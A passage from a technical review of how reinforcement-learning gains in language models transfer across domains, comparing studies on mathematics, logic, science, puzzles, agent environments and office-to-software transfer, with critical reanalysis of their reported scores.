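| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In these results, transfer depends more on the test domain than on the training domain. Mathematics scores rise by roughly 20 points whatever the model trains on, and knights-and-knaves training helps almost as much as mathematics training. Logic and puzzle scores rise a great deal with training in the same domain but little with training in any other. The copy of the model trained on logic went from 21% to 98% on the logic test, while the other three copies ended between 26% and 33%.

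Small differences within a column mean little. At the first step the four copies were almost identical, but their MATH500 scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. Logic training gained 24.2 points partly because it started from the lowest score, and it finished two points behind science training.

The science column is poor evidence that training on mathematics or logic helps with science. Guessing scores about 25% on GPQA, but the copies started between 8% and 11%, evidently because they were failing to name an option in a readable way. The model reached 19.6% after mathematics training and 21.5% after logic training, both still below chance. It reached 36.9% after science training, but that training data consisted of multiple-choice questions, so the model also practised the form of the test.

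The logic column, however, can be checked against an independent study, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which used knights-and-knaves puzzles with an older and larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Mathematics training raised the model's score from 17.9% to 26.7%, and training on the puzzles themselves raised it to 94.3%. Those gains of 8.9 and 76.4 points are within 0.2 points of the ones in the table. Such a close match is partly luck, but the large gap between training on the puzzles and training on something else looks reliable.

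### Gains inside and outside the training domain

Evidence from models that other groups have published is broader but messier. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open RL-trained models with the models they started from. Their 16 tests cover mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking statements against a table. On average the trained models gained 2.87 points on tests from their own training domains and lost 3.19 points on the others.

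These averages depend on a few extreme cases. Three models from one project, Absolute Zero, account for almost all of the average gain in trained domains. Without them, that gain falls to 0.2 points and the average loss in other domains grows to 4.1. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they had trained on. The medians also show a gain in trained domains (+1.7) and a loss in others (−2.5), so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

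Hu and colleagues also report odds ratios. The odds of success are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a model that improves from 50% to 60% raises its odds from 1 to 1.5, an odds ratio of 1.5. A ratio above 1 means improvement. The accompanying statistical test pools a domain's tests without treating them as one exam. Averaging these ratios across models can mislead. The mean outside ratio is 1.32 only because one model has a ratio of 8.5, while the other 17 average about 0.9.

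Some losses outside the training domains have little to do with reasoning. Skywork's open o1-style model, trained on mathematics and code, dropped from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, which asks whether or not a table supports a statement. Random guessing would score about 50% if the answers were readable, so a score of 7.1% suggests that many were not.

Published models differ in data, algorithm and starting point, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B themselves, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive subjects, with 40,000 problems per copy. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points inside its domain (odds ratio 1.19) and lost 1.8 points outside it (odds ratio 0.93). It improved on code but not on law, finance and medicine taken together. None of the three copies made a statistically significant overall gain outside its domain.

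This starting model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, so it wrote long, orderly solutions before the experiment began. Learning to write this way is much of what a raw model gains from RL on an unrelated domain. This makes the experiment a stricter test of transferred skill, but it understates what a less prepared model would gain.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had no such preparation. It gained 6.5 points inside mathematics and 1.4 outside, with an outside odds ratio of 1.06, significant by their test. They list this run among the variants that fail to improve generalisation, because the gap between inside and outside is about five points in both runs. The gap is indeed similar, but the outside change has gone from a loss to a gain. Single tests show how different the two maps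 are (scores in per cent, before and after mathematics training).

| Test | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 84.2 → 87.1 | 44.4 → 51.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 → 68.9 | 49.4 → 53.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 → 51.4 | 56.1 → 39.5 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 → 58.5 | 58.7 → 58.5 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 → 44.7 | 28.5 → 30.0 |
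| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 → 23.3 | 20.1 → 53.5 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 → 63.6 | 46.7 → 51.8 |

After mathematics training, Llama's score rose by 33 points in medicine and slightly in finance, hardly changed in law, and fell sharply on one of the code tests. The medical gain more likely came from Llama starting to reason before choosing an option, or to state its choice readably, than from learning that much medicine. The two models' results agree closely on only two tests: HumanEval, where both gained almost four points, and LegalBench, where neither changed much.

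Training the distilled model on knowledge-intensive problems improved its mathematics but lowered its scores on knowledge-intensive tests, with FinBench falling from 52.0% to 41.4%. Training it on code instead raised its BigCodeBench score from 11.2% to 25.3% but lowered its HumanEval score by 12 points. Tasks within a domain as broad as "code" or "knowledge" can differ as much as tasks from different domains.

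More training widened the gap between results inside and outside the training domain. Hu and colleagues saved the mathematics-trained model every 100 steps. At step 100 it had gained 1.7 points inside its domain and lost 0.3 outside. By step 1,200 it had gained 4.7 points inside and lost 1.5 outside.

### A model that sets its own problems

The three Absolute Zero models in Hu and colleagues' sample are of special interest because self-training is the purest form of the loop in which a model improves from its own search. Earlier self-training methods such as STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023) alternated between filtering a model's own solutions by their answers and training on them, but people wrote the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes the problems too. It produces a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to establish the right answer. The same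 model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. It gets the most reward for writing problems that it can solve, but only rarely.

*Absolute Zero* reports that training only on small coding tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter coder model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, compared with an average gain of 0.65 points for code models trained with ordinary RL. Hu and colleagues, who count only code as the training domain and mathematics as outside it, found a different pattern at each of three model sizes.

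| Size (billion weights) | Change inside / outside | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | MBPP (code) | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6.3 / +2.6 | 43.4 → 42.4 | 41.2 → 37.0 | 67.3 → 56.0 | 15.9 → 20.0 |
| 7 | +30.1 / −23.3 | 11.4 → 80.1 | 49.6 → 66.2 | 0.5 → 76.8 | 61.7 → 17.5 |
| 14 | +25.0 / +24.3 | 24.5 → 8.3 | 5.6 → 18.0 | 5.0 → 81.7 | 4.0 → 10.7 |

Read only by its inside and outside averages, the 7-billion version looks like an extreme specialist. Yet it improved on all four mathematics tests, on MedQA and on TabFact. The loss of 23 points outside must come mainly from LegalBench, since Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of problems and no other outside test fell by more than eight points. On mathematics, their result agrees with the project's claim. (Another table in *Breaking Barriers* gives this model's outside change as −38.8, without explaining the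 difference.)

The starting scores explain most of the confusion. A 7-billion-parameter coder model cannot really be worse at MBPP than the 3-billion version, yet it solved 0.5% of the problems and the smaller model solved 67%. Nor can a 14-billion-parameter model really be eight times worse than either at MATH500. Hu and colleagues ran each model with its default chat format, which probably suited the starting models badly. The trained versions had learned to answer in a fixed format, so an unknown share of their gains comes from the format rather than from skill. The three patterns are therefore no evidence about how the effect of self-training changes with model size.

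### Other maps of the same ground

The studies disagree most openly about mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues found that mathematics training helps with code. Li, Pan and colleagues concluded the opposite because the average score on their two code tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6% after training on competition-style problems. But only the MBPP score fell, from 64.8% to 39.2%, while the HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%. Training on Countdown puzzles alone lowered the HumanEval score to 23.8%.

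The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, can determine whether such an effect is positive or negative. Li, Pan and colleagues trained the base model on knights-and-knaves puzzles with one template and then tested it on MBPP. With the training template it scored 51.8%, 13 points below the untrained model. It scored 64.4% with the template that Qwen's developers supply, almost no loss, and 3.0% with no template. An instruction-trained copy solved 73.2% of MATH500 with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's.

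The same paper's large gain from code to logic is not good evidence of transfer. Training on code raised the base model's score on zebra puzzles, in which clues about several houses determine who lives where, from 0.3% to 31.2%. The instruction-trained version of the model scored 31.5% before any RL and 32.1% after code training. Training on mathematics or puzzles also raised the base model's score to between 18% and 35%, so almost any training was enough to make its answers readable.

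In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, the largest collection of problems for such experiments. It has 92,000 examples from mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each domain. To try to rule out gains in form, they continued every run until its accuracy levelled off. At both sizes, mathematics, code and science improved after training on nearly any domain, whereas logic, simulation and tables needed their own data. These results agree with the map of Yang, Wang and colleagues.

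Transfer depends on difficulty as well as subject. In the Guru study, training on other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and code tests, but raised them much less on harder tests such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. The study also trained the smaller model on two sets of mathematics problems, one unfiltered and one mainly hard. The hard set gave better results on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but worse results on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%), where accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. It did little harm on the harder code and table tests, and it raised the score on one of them.

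Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, found larger transfer than the other studies here. Their library generates fresh problems of more than 100 types, each with a program that checks the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%, and training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points. Scores on ARC, a test of inferring rules from coloured grids, fell by about two points in both cases where they tested it, and scores on games stayed level. Mathematics again improved whichever category the model trained on, while unfamiliar kinds of task did not. The 0.8% starting score in geometry looks like another case where the checker couldn't read the untrained model's answers. Part of the training reward was for answering in the right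 form, so some of the gain may reflect better formatting.

A newer study, *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), differs from the Guru study on which domains are most useful to train on. It drew mostly on Guru's sources but used 1,000 problems per domain and the small Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Tables were among the best domains to train on, and mathematics was the worst. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. In the Guru study, simulation gained little from any other domain. The difference may be because the smaller model started at only 15% on the simulation tests from CruxEval, so it had more to gain from learning to answer properly.

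### Shared structure or earlier reading

Researchers offer two main explanations for why some domains help others. According to Hu and colleagues, training transfers between tasks that call for similar reasoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues and the Guru study suggest that transfer depends on how much of the target domain the model saw in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which it reads enormous amounts of text. If a model has read millions of worked mathematics problems, practice on anything that rewards careful reasoning may bring that knowledge out, but a model that has rarely seen a knights-and-knaves puzzle has little to bring out and has to learn from puzzles.

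Hu and colleagues compared the structure of reasoning across domains and found that mathematics and code were the most similar pair. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong reasoning model, solve 1,470 of their test problems, and a second model labelled each reasoning step as planning, setting up, carrying out, checking and so on. They then compared how often each label occurs in each domain using the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive domain, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive domain.

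But this measure is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why logic training gave 24.2 points on mathematics while mathematics training gave 9.0 on logic. Hu and colleagues have the same problem with knowledge-intensive training, which helped mathematics although mathematics training did not help knowledge-intensive tasks. They suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning. That would explain the direction of transfer, but they added this explanation after seeing the result, and it does not explain why knowledge-intensive training failed in its own domain. The pretraining explanation predicts the asymmetry without an added assumption, since mathematics is the domain most covered in the Qwen models' pretraining data.

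Two more results favour pretraining. Logic and puzzles ought to be close relatives in structure, as the puzzles include many of a logical kind, yet logic training gave only 3.4 points on puzzles, no more than mathematics did. And Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on the same generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then tested them on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved by 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 1.1. The training tasks and the test were identical, so similarity between them cannot explain the difference, but a difference in what the two models had read can. (Part of Qwen's gain may again be form. On GSM8K, where the prompt contained eight worked examples, both models gained only 0.5 points.)

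Structure explains some other results better than pretraining does. Training on tables helps a model with simulation three times as much as training on mathematics does. How much the model has read about simulation cannot explain this difference, because the model and the target are the same in both runs. The pretraining account also has trouble explaining why Hu and colleagues' distilled model did not improve on law and medicine after mathematics training, since the web has plenty of text on both. Perhaps these tests depend on recalling particular facts, which better reasoning does not supply.

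Yang, Liu and colleagues looked at the matter from inside the training process. A gradient is the list of small weight changes that would most quickly increase a model's error on some data, and training steps in the opposite direction. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for domains A and B. After a step of size η on domain A, the error on B is approximately

L_B(θ − η g_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η ⟨g_A, g_B⟩,

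where θ stands for the weights and ⟨g_A, g_B⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point roughly the same way. A step on A then helps B as well. If the gradients point in opposite directions, it does harm. The overlap between problems in the strategy model of the previous section plays much the same part.

They compressed the gradients of the model's last four layers, averaged them over recent steps and compared the averages across the six domains. Tables aligned with simulation, science and logic. Mathematics and code aligned weakly with every other domain, often negatively, and least of all with each other. Hu and colleagues' step labels suggested the opposite, since mathematics and code were the closest pair there.

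Yang, Liu and colleagues also attribute this to pretraining. Their models had already been pretrained on so much mathematics and code that RL on these domains only refines specialised habits. On this view, heavy pretraining on a domain makes it easy to improve through RL on other domains, but also means that RL on it does little for them. This combined account fits more of the results than either explanation alone. Nobody has tested it properly, however, because none of these studies measured what was in the models' pretraining data, and Qwen's developers do not publish theirs. Researchers could repeat the experiment with an open model whose pretraining text is public, count the documents from each domain, and check whether the counts predict the gains.

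If pretraining explains most of these gains, a gain in mathematics after logic training comes mainly from the model using methods it already had more often, while a gain in an unfamiliar domain may involve new methods. The Guru study offers some support for this. After training on all six domains, both sizes of model solved more zebra puzzles than their base models at every number of attempts tested. On AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger one never did. The study notes that changing the sampling settings shifts how results vary with the number of attempts, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

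### Order and mixtures

A developer who wants a model to be good at several things has to decide on an order, or mix everything. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained models on one domain and then on another, and found that the order can matter more than the choice of domains. (They scored these models differently from those in their first experiment, so a model trained only on mathematics scores 82.8% on MATH500 here and 66.3% there.)

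Training on mathematics and then science brought the model to 83% on mathematics and 41% on science, slightly better than a specialist in each. The reverse order gave 78% and 25%. Guessing would also score 25%, so the mathematics training had wiped out nearly everything the model had gained in science. Training on logic or puzzles after science instead lowered the science score by less than one point. Science and logic also interfered with each other. A logic specialist solved 88.1% of the logic test, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on science afterwards and 80.5% for one trained on science beforehand.

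Three domains can be ordered in six ways. The table gives the best and worst orders for mathematics, science and logic, with a mixture of all three for comparison.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
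| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

Every order that put mathematics before science beat every order that put it after, and the same was true when puzzles replaced logic. Yang, Wang and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps models best retain what they gain from the domain trained last, and mathematics loses the least by going early because training on any domain improves it. That does not explain why, among the later subjects, only mathematics erased the science gain.

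Mixing gave the best average in both sets of three domains, although mathematics did better in the best sequence. The mixture's lead over the logic specialist (95.4% against 88.1%) is hard to interpret because a model trained only on logic had reached 97.7% under the first experiment's scoring.

Training on a mixture of domains can also hurt performance. When Li, Pan and colleagues combined mathematics with puzzles, the average on code tests fell to 44.9%, compared with 64.2% after mathematics alone and 71.4% after puzzles alone. Adding code to the mixture fixed this and produced their best overall average, 56.6%, against 50.9% for the best pair. However, the puzzle average was 49.7%, down from 62.0% after training on puzzles alone. Their results suggest including every domain one cares about in the mixture, because performance on an omitted domain can drop sharply.

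Hu and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 13,333 problems from each of their three domains, and it gained 1.9 points on code but lost 3.6 on mathematics. Their measurements are too unstable for us to attribute the loss to the mixture, since two runs trained on mathematics for one epoch scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH500.

Yang, Liu and colleagues used their gradient measurements to build a scheduler that picks the domain for each training step, and it outperformed an equal mixture on two models. It favours domains on which the model is currently learning and whose gradients agree with those of the other domains, with most of the weight on agreement. After the same amount of training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 33.9% over six domains with the scheduler and 31.8% with equal mixing, up from 17.8% before training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 31.3% with the scheduler and 29.2% with equal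 mixing, up from 22.2%.

A scheduler based only on how fast the model was learning spent about half its steps on science and did no better than equal mixing. On Llama it did slightly worse. Fast learning in one domain is therefore a poor guide to whether the others benefit. The gradient scheduler gave mathematics the fewest steps, yet mathematics scores held steady or improved.

### Breadth from generated environments

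If no single domain teaches every skill, a model can be trained on several. The Guru study trained models on its full collection of domains and compared them with three published models built from the same Qwen2.5 base but trained mainly on mathematics or science. At seven billion weights, the Guru model averaged 43.3% across 17 tests, compared with 35.4% for the best of the others. Much of the lead comes from domains that only Guru covers. On zebra puzzles, for example, it scored 39.4% and the others scored at most 1%.

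Two of the 17 tests came from outside all six training domains. On one of them, the instruction-following test IFEval, broad training brought little measurable advantage. The smaller Guru model scored 35.8%, below two of its three rivals, and the version with 32 billion weights led its rivals by only 0.2 points. On the other, a mixed set of questions called LiveBench, the smaller model came second and the larger one first. Broad training gave the Guru models the best averages, but specialists still beat them on some tests within the six domains. On MATH500, for example, the smaller Guru model scored 77% and a rival trained on mathematics scored 87%.

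Programs that generate problems make it easier to add breadth, because they need no human-written answers and can produce unlimited problems. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on some tasks in a category, then tested it on a task from the same category that they had held back. Scores rose modestly, with gains ranging from 2 points in cognition to 11.7 in algebra. In games, the model went from solving none of the problems to 3.3%. The smaller gains may be due to chance, since the study used only 50 test problems per category and three runs.

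*RLVE* (2025) trained a strong reasoning model with three billion weights on 400 generated environments, each of which adjusts its difficulty as the model improves. Training on all 400 together raised the model's average score by 3.4 points on six reasoning benchmarks kept out of the training. Continuing the model's original RL raised it by 0.5 points and used more than three times the compute. The 3.4-point gain is better evidence of transfer than the gains of 20 or 30 points in other studies, because the starting model already reasoned at length and wrote readable answers, so the new training could not gain points simply by teaching it to do either.

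A program can check the answers in all of these benchmarks and in the 400 environments. These results show that practice on many checkable tasks helps with other checkable tasks, most of them short questions with a single answer. Working for hours with tools is a different kind of task, and training on more puzzles may not prepare an agent for it.

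## Whether agent skills carry over to other kinds of work

Puzzles and short questions leave out most of what an agent has to do. An agent updating a company's budget may open a dozen files, make forty tool calls and read a hundred thousand tokens. It needs some accounting, but it also needs skills that aren't specific to any subject. It has to examine its environment, for example to notice that a column holds formulas. It has to plan, keep track of what it has found and changed, and check the result before it stops. It also has to use a particular interface, with its own commands and error messages.

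Only the last of these skills is specific to one setting. If training improves the others, practice on office work could make an agent better at repairing software. But many benchmarks share the same tools, so an agent that has become familiar with an interface can appear to have gained a broader skill. Scores alone cannot distinguish the two, so the better studies also examine how the agent worked.

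### Five environments, one at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each of five text environments. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it finds its way through a grid. They then tested every copy in all five environments. The table gives the change in the average score, in points.

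| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

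The copies gained an average of 41 points in the environment they trained on and 3.4 points in the others. BabyAI accounts for about 60% of the gains in other environments because its score rises whatever the model trains on, much as mathematics scores did in the single-domain experiments. Without BabyAI as a test, the average gain in the other environments is under 2 points.

The clearest transfer is from SearchQA to WebShop, where the agent seems to reuse its reading and searching skills. The untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and picked poorly from the results. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and found the right item. An agent trained on ALFWorld showed no such skill on SearchQA, where it kept sending nearly the same query.

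State tracking transferred badly. Xi and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts by cause. On WebShop, lost or contradictory state caused 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere.

Training carried over far better to harder tasks in the same environment. After practising only the easy half of WebShop's tasks, the model's score on the hard half rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. On SearchQA, the same kind of training raised the score on the hard half only from 10.4% to 21.1%. Perhaps the main difficulty in a shop simulator is learning the interface, while hard questions also require facts and better searches.

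### Did the interface cause the losses?

The worst result in the table is the drop in WebShop performance after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute it to BabyAI's interface, which lists the allowed actions at every step, so the agent learns to depend on the list and fails without it.

Their results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, make this doubtful, because dependence on the list should have hurt both models on the same benchmarks. The smaller model trained on the same BabyAI tasks with the same lists, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4%. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2% to 4.5%, while the larger model's had risen slightly. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run, so some of these changes may be chance.

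Xi and colleagues also suggest that ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to transfer to because they reject badly phrased actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. But TextCraft matches ALFWorld on all five properties they use to classify environments, and most copies improved on it. The conference version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", where the earlier version has "weaker". "Unstable" fits the results for two models, which moved in opposite directions.

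Training a model on one environment after another did little to lower its scores on the environments it had already learned. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly above a specialist, and its WebShop score stayed at about 86%. Scores changed more on environments the model had not trained on. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3% to 23.0%. Training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order.

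### How much survives the training

Another study of small environments found mostly losses. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model could do almost nothing on WebShop or SciWorld at first, so they prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of RL on WebShop, and the other had imitated expert solutions from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

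In 16 of 18 tests on environments outside the training, the trained model scored lower than the starting model. The study can therefore compare only how much each environment made the model forget. The table covers the model that began with imitation. Its last column gives the average change, in points, over the three environments the model didn't train on.

| Trained on | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Gain in its own environment | Change in the other three |
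|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that information-rich observations and tasks that need complex planning protect a model's other abilities. Realism doesn't seem to matter, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage than training on ALFWorld's household chores, even on the SciWorld test, which ALFWorld resembles.

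The measure of planning is weak. It counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it largely reflects how often the model fails. Ranking the four environments by the starting model's failure rate gives exactly the same order. The amount learned matters too. When Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, the average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points. Longer training on SciWorld raised its loss from 2.2 to 4.0, though ALFWorld still caused the largest loss.

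The evidence on information is better because Liu and colleagues changed it directly. In half of the training attempts, they kept the task the same but added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a shopping page, so the agent had to pick out what mattered. For the model first trained by imitation, this raised the average score outside the training environment by 4.4 points after WebShop training and by a little over one point after ALFWorld or Sokoban training. The scores were still below the starting model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, so the distractions reduced forgetting without producing much transfer.

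Written reasoning seems to matter more. An agent trained on ALFWorld scored 30.5% on WebShop if it reasoned step by step before acting, and 1.0% if it acted immediately. In the environment it was trained on, the model that acted immediately sometimes did better. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learns shortcuts that work only there. They report some of the losses as falls of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate, but the raw scores support the claim. However, they switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the collapse could come from the test alone. Testing the starting model without reasoning would show how much.

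Imitation before RL helped the model retain its WebShop skill but made it lose more of its Sokoban skill, which the imitation data did not cover. During Sokoban training, the WebShop score of the model trained only through RL fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while that of the model with an imitation stage fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. After WebShop training, the model without imitation held its Sokoban score (12.5% to 12.8%), while the other fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The imitation data for WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own unfiltered attempts, including failures, so mere exposure to an environment seems to help preserve what the model can do there.

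### Thirteen thousand environments

Training an agent in thousands of environments might keep it from relying on shortcuts that work in only one. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, built about 13,000 environments by taking programming exercises apart. One exercise is to find the number closest to K in a sorted list. In its environment, the agent cannot see the list or write a program, but it can ask for the list's length and for K, look up one position at a time, and submit an answer. With the hidden list 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and K = 8, it might uncover the values 9, 2 and 5, then submit 9.

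A language model wrote the environments, and a program checked that each one had a solution. Du and colleagues kept tasks that needed at least ten tool calls and four different tools, and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved at most a quarter of the time. They trained five models with GRPO and tested them on six outside benchmarks, including customer-service conversations, ALFWorld and exam questions. The models' average gains ranged from 2.4 to 7.3 points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved the most, from 42.3% to 49.6%, including gains of 14 points on ALFWorld and 13 on a test of customer service in a shop.

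Planning seems to be the skill that transferred. When asked to heat a tomato and throw it away, the untrained model went straight to the fridge. The trained model first listed the steps and the likely places to look, then went to the fridge. The smallest model, with seven billion weights, learned less useful behavior. It made the most tool calls of any model, often because it repeated a failed call with the same arguments.

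Du and colleagues also compared RL with two kinds of imitation on the 32-billion-weight model.

| Training | New CodeGym environments | Average of outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Imitating the correct sequences of tool calls | 65.6% | 41.3% |
| Imitating a stronger model's successful attempts | 75.0% | 47.9% |
| RL | 81.0% | 49.6% |

They conclude that imitation generalises poorly and that agents need to learn actively, but their results support this only for imitating tool calls generated by a program. Imitating a stronger model gained 5.6 points from 10,000 recorded attempts, while RL gained 7.3 points and used about 400,000 attempts over 100 steps. Both sets of demonstrations solved the same kind of task, so the stronger model's were probably more useful because they included its reasoning about what to do next. This suggests that records used for distilling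 scaffolds should contain the reasons for each step as well as the steps.

### From office work to software

The boldest claim of transfer comes from two papers published in August 2026 about the same trained model. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues report its scores in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, and Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues analyse its behaviour more closely in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks, none of them software engineering, that involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web pages and files. A successful attempt at a task typically takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

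The untrained model rarely completed a task, so RL with a pass-or-fail reward would have had little to reinforce. The model therefore first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. It then trained with RL on the same tasks, with a reward equal to the share of a task's criteria it met. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After | Change in points |
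|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work, same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

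Some of the tests are more independent of the training than others. Toolathlon inspired the office tasks, which reuse some of its tool servers, and its scores influenced the choice of model and teacher. SWE-Bench Pro is the best evidence of transfer because the training contained no repositories. The training did include terminal work, though, so the interface was partly familiar.

All of these results come from one training run, and Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Treating the two scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of 1.5 to 10 points for the gain. The gain is therefore probably not due to chance in which tasks the test contains, but another training run could give a different result. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks.

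To find out what had changed, Ritchie and colleagues took 103 tasks that the original model had failed and the trained one had solved. Another language model identified where each failed attempt went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records. They sorted the differences into four behaviours.

- The trained model set better local goals. Asked how often homepage clicks led to store visits, the original divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, remarked that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided visits by clicks.
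- It kept a more accurate picture of its surroundings. The original discarded spreadsheet cells that held formulas, while the trained model reopened the file to read their computed values.
- It held on to requirements. While repairing an overloaded timetable, the original chose a course that it had already identified as breaking the rules.
- It checked more meaningful things. In a library task, the original confirmed that its own partial list of 44 books was readable. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and found the same 347 authors in both.

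Similar pairs appeared in software repairs. But the researchers chose cases where the trained model succeeded, so some difference in its favour was bound to appear, and they did not look for the same mistakes in its failures. Also, 12 of the 103 cases come from the office holdout, but the trained model solved only 11 of those 40 tasks in the scored run, so at least one case must come from another run.

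Counts over all 731 software tasks avoid the selection problem. The share of attempts that ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and tests came earlier. Repeated material fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what the agent read. The average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. Checking one's work therefore has the best evidence of transfer from office tasks to software, followed by keeping track of what one has read. No such count exists for remembering requirements.

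Part of the improvement may come from persistence. During training, an attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for effort. Even an attempt that met none could earn this by making six tool calls, using a variety of tools and ending normally. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this effort reward may explain some of the gains in starting and finishing tasks, but they did not train a version without it. Ritchie and colleagues do not mention it in their description of the reward. Some of the improvement may also come from the imitation stage, in which the model copied 3,000 successful attempts by a capable agent and may have picked up that agent's general habits. The experiment does not separate this from the effect of RL.

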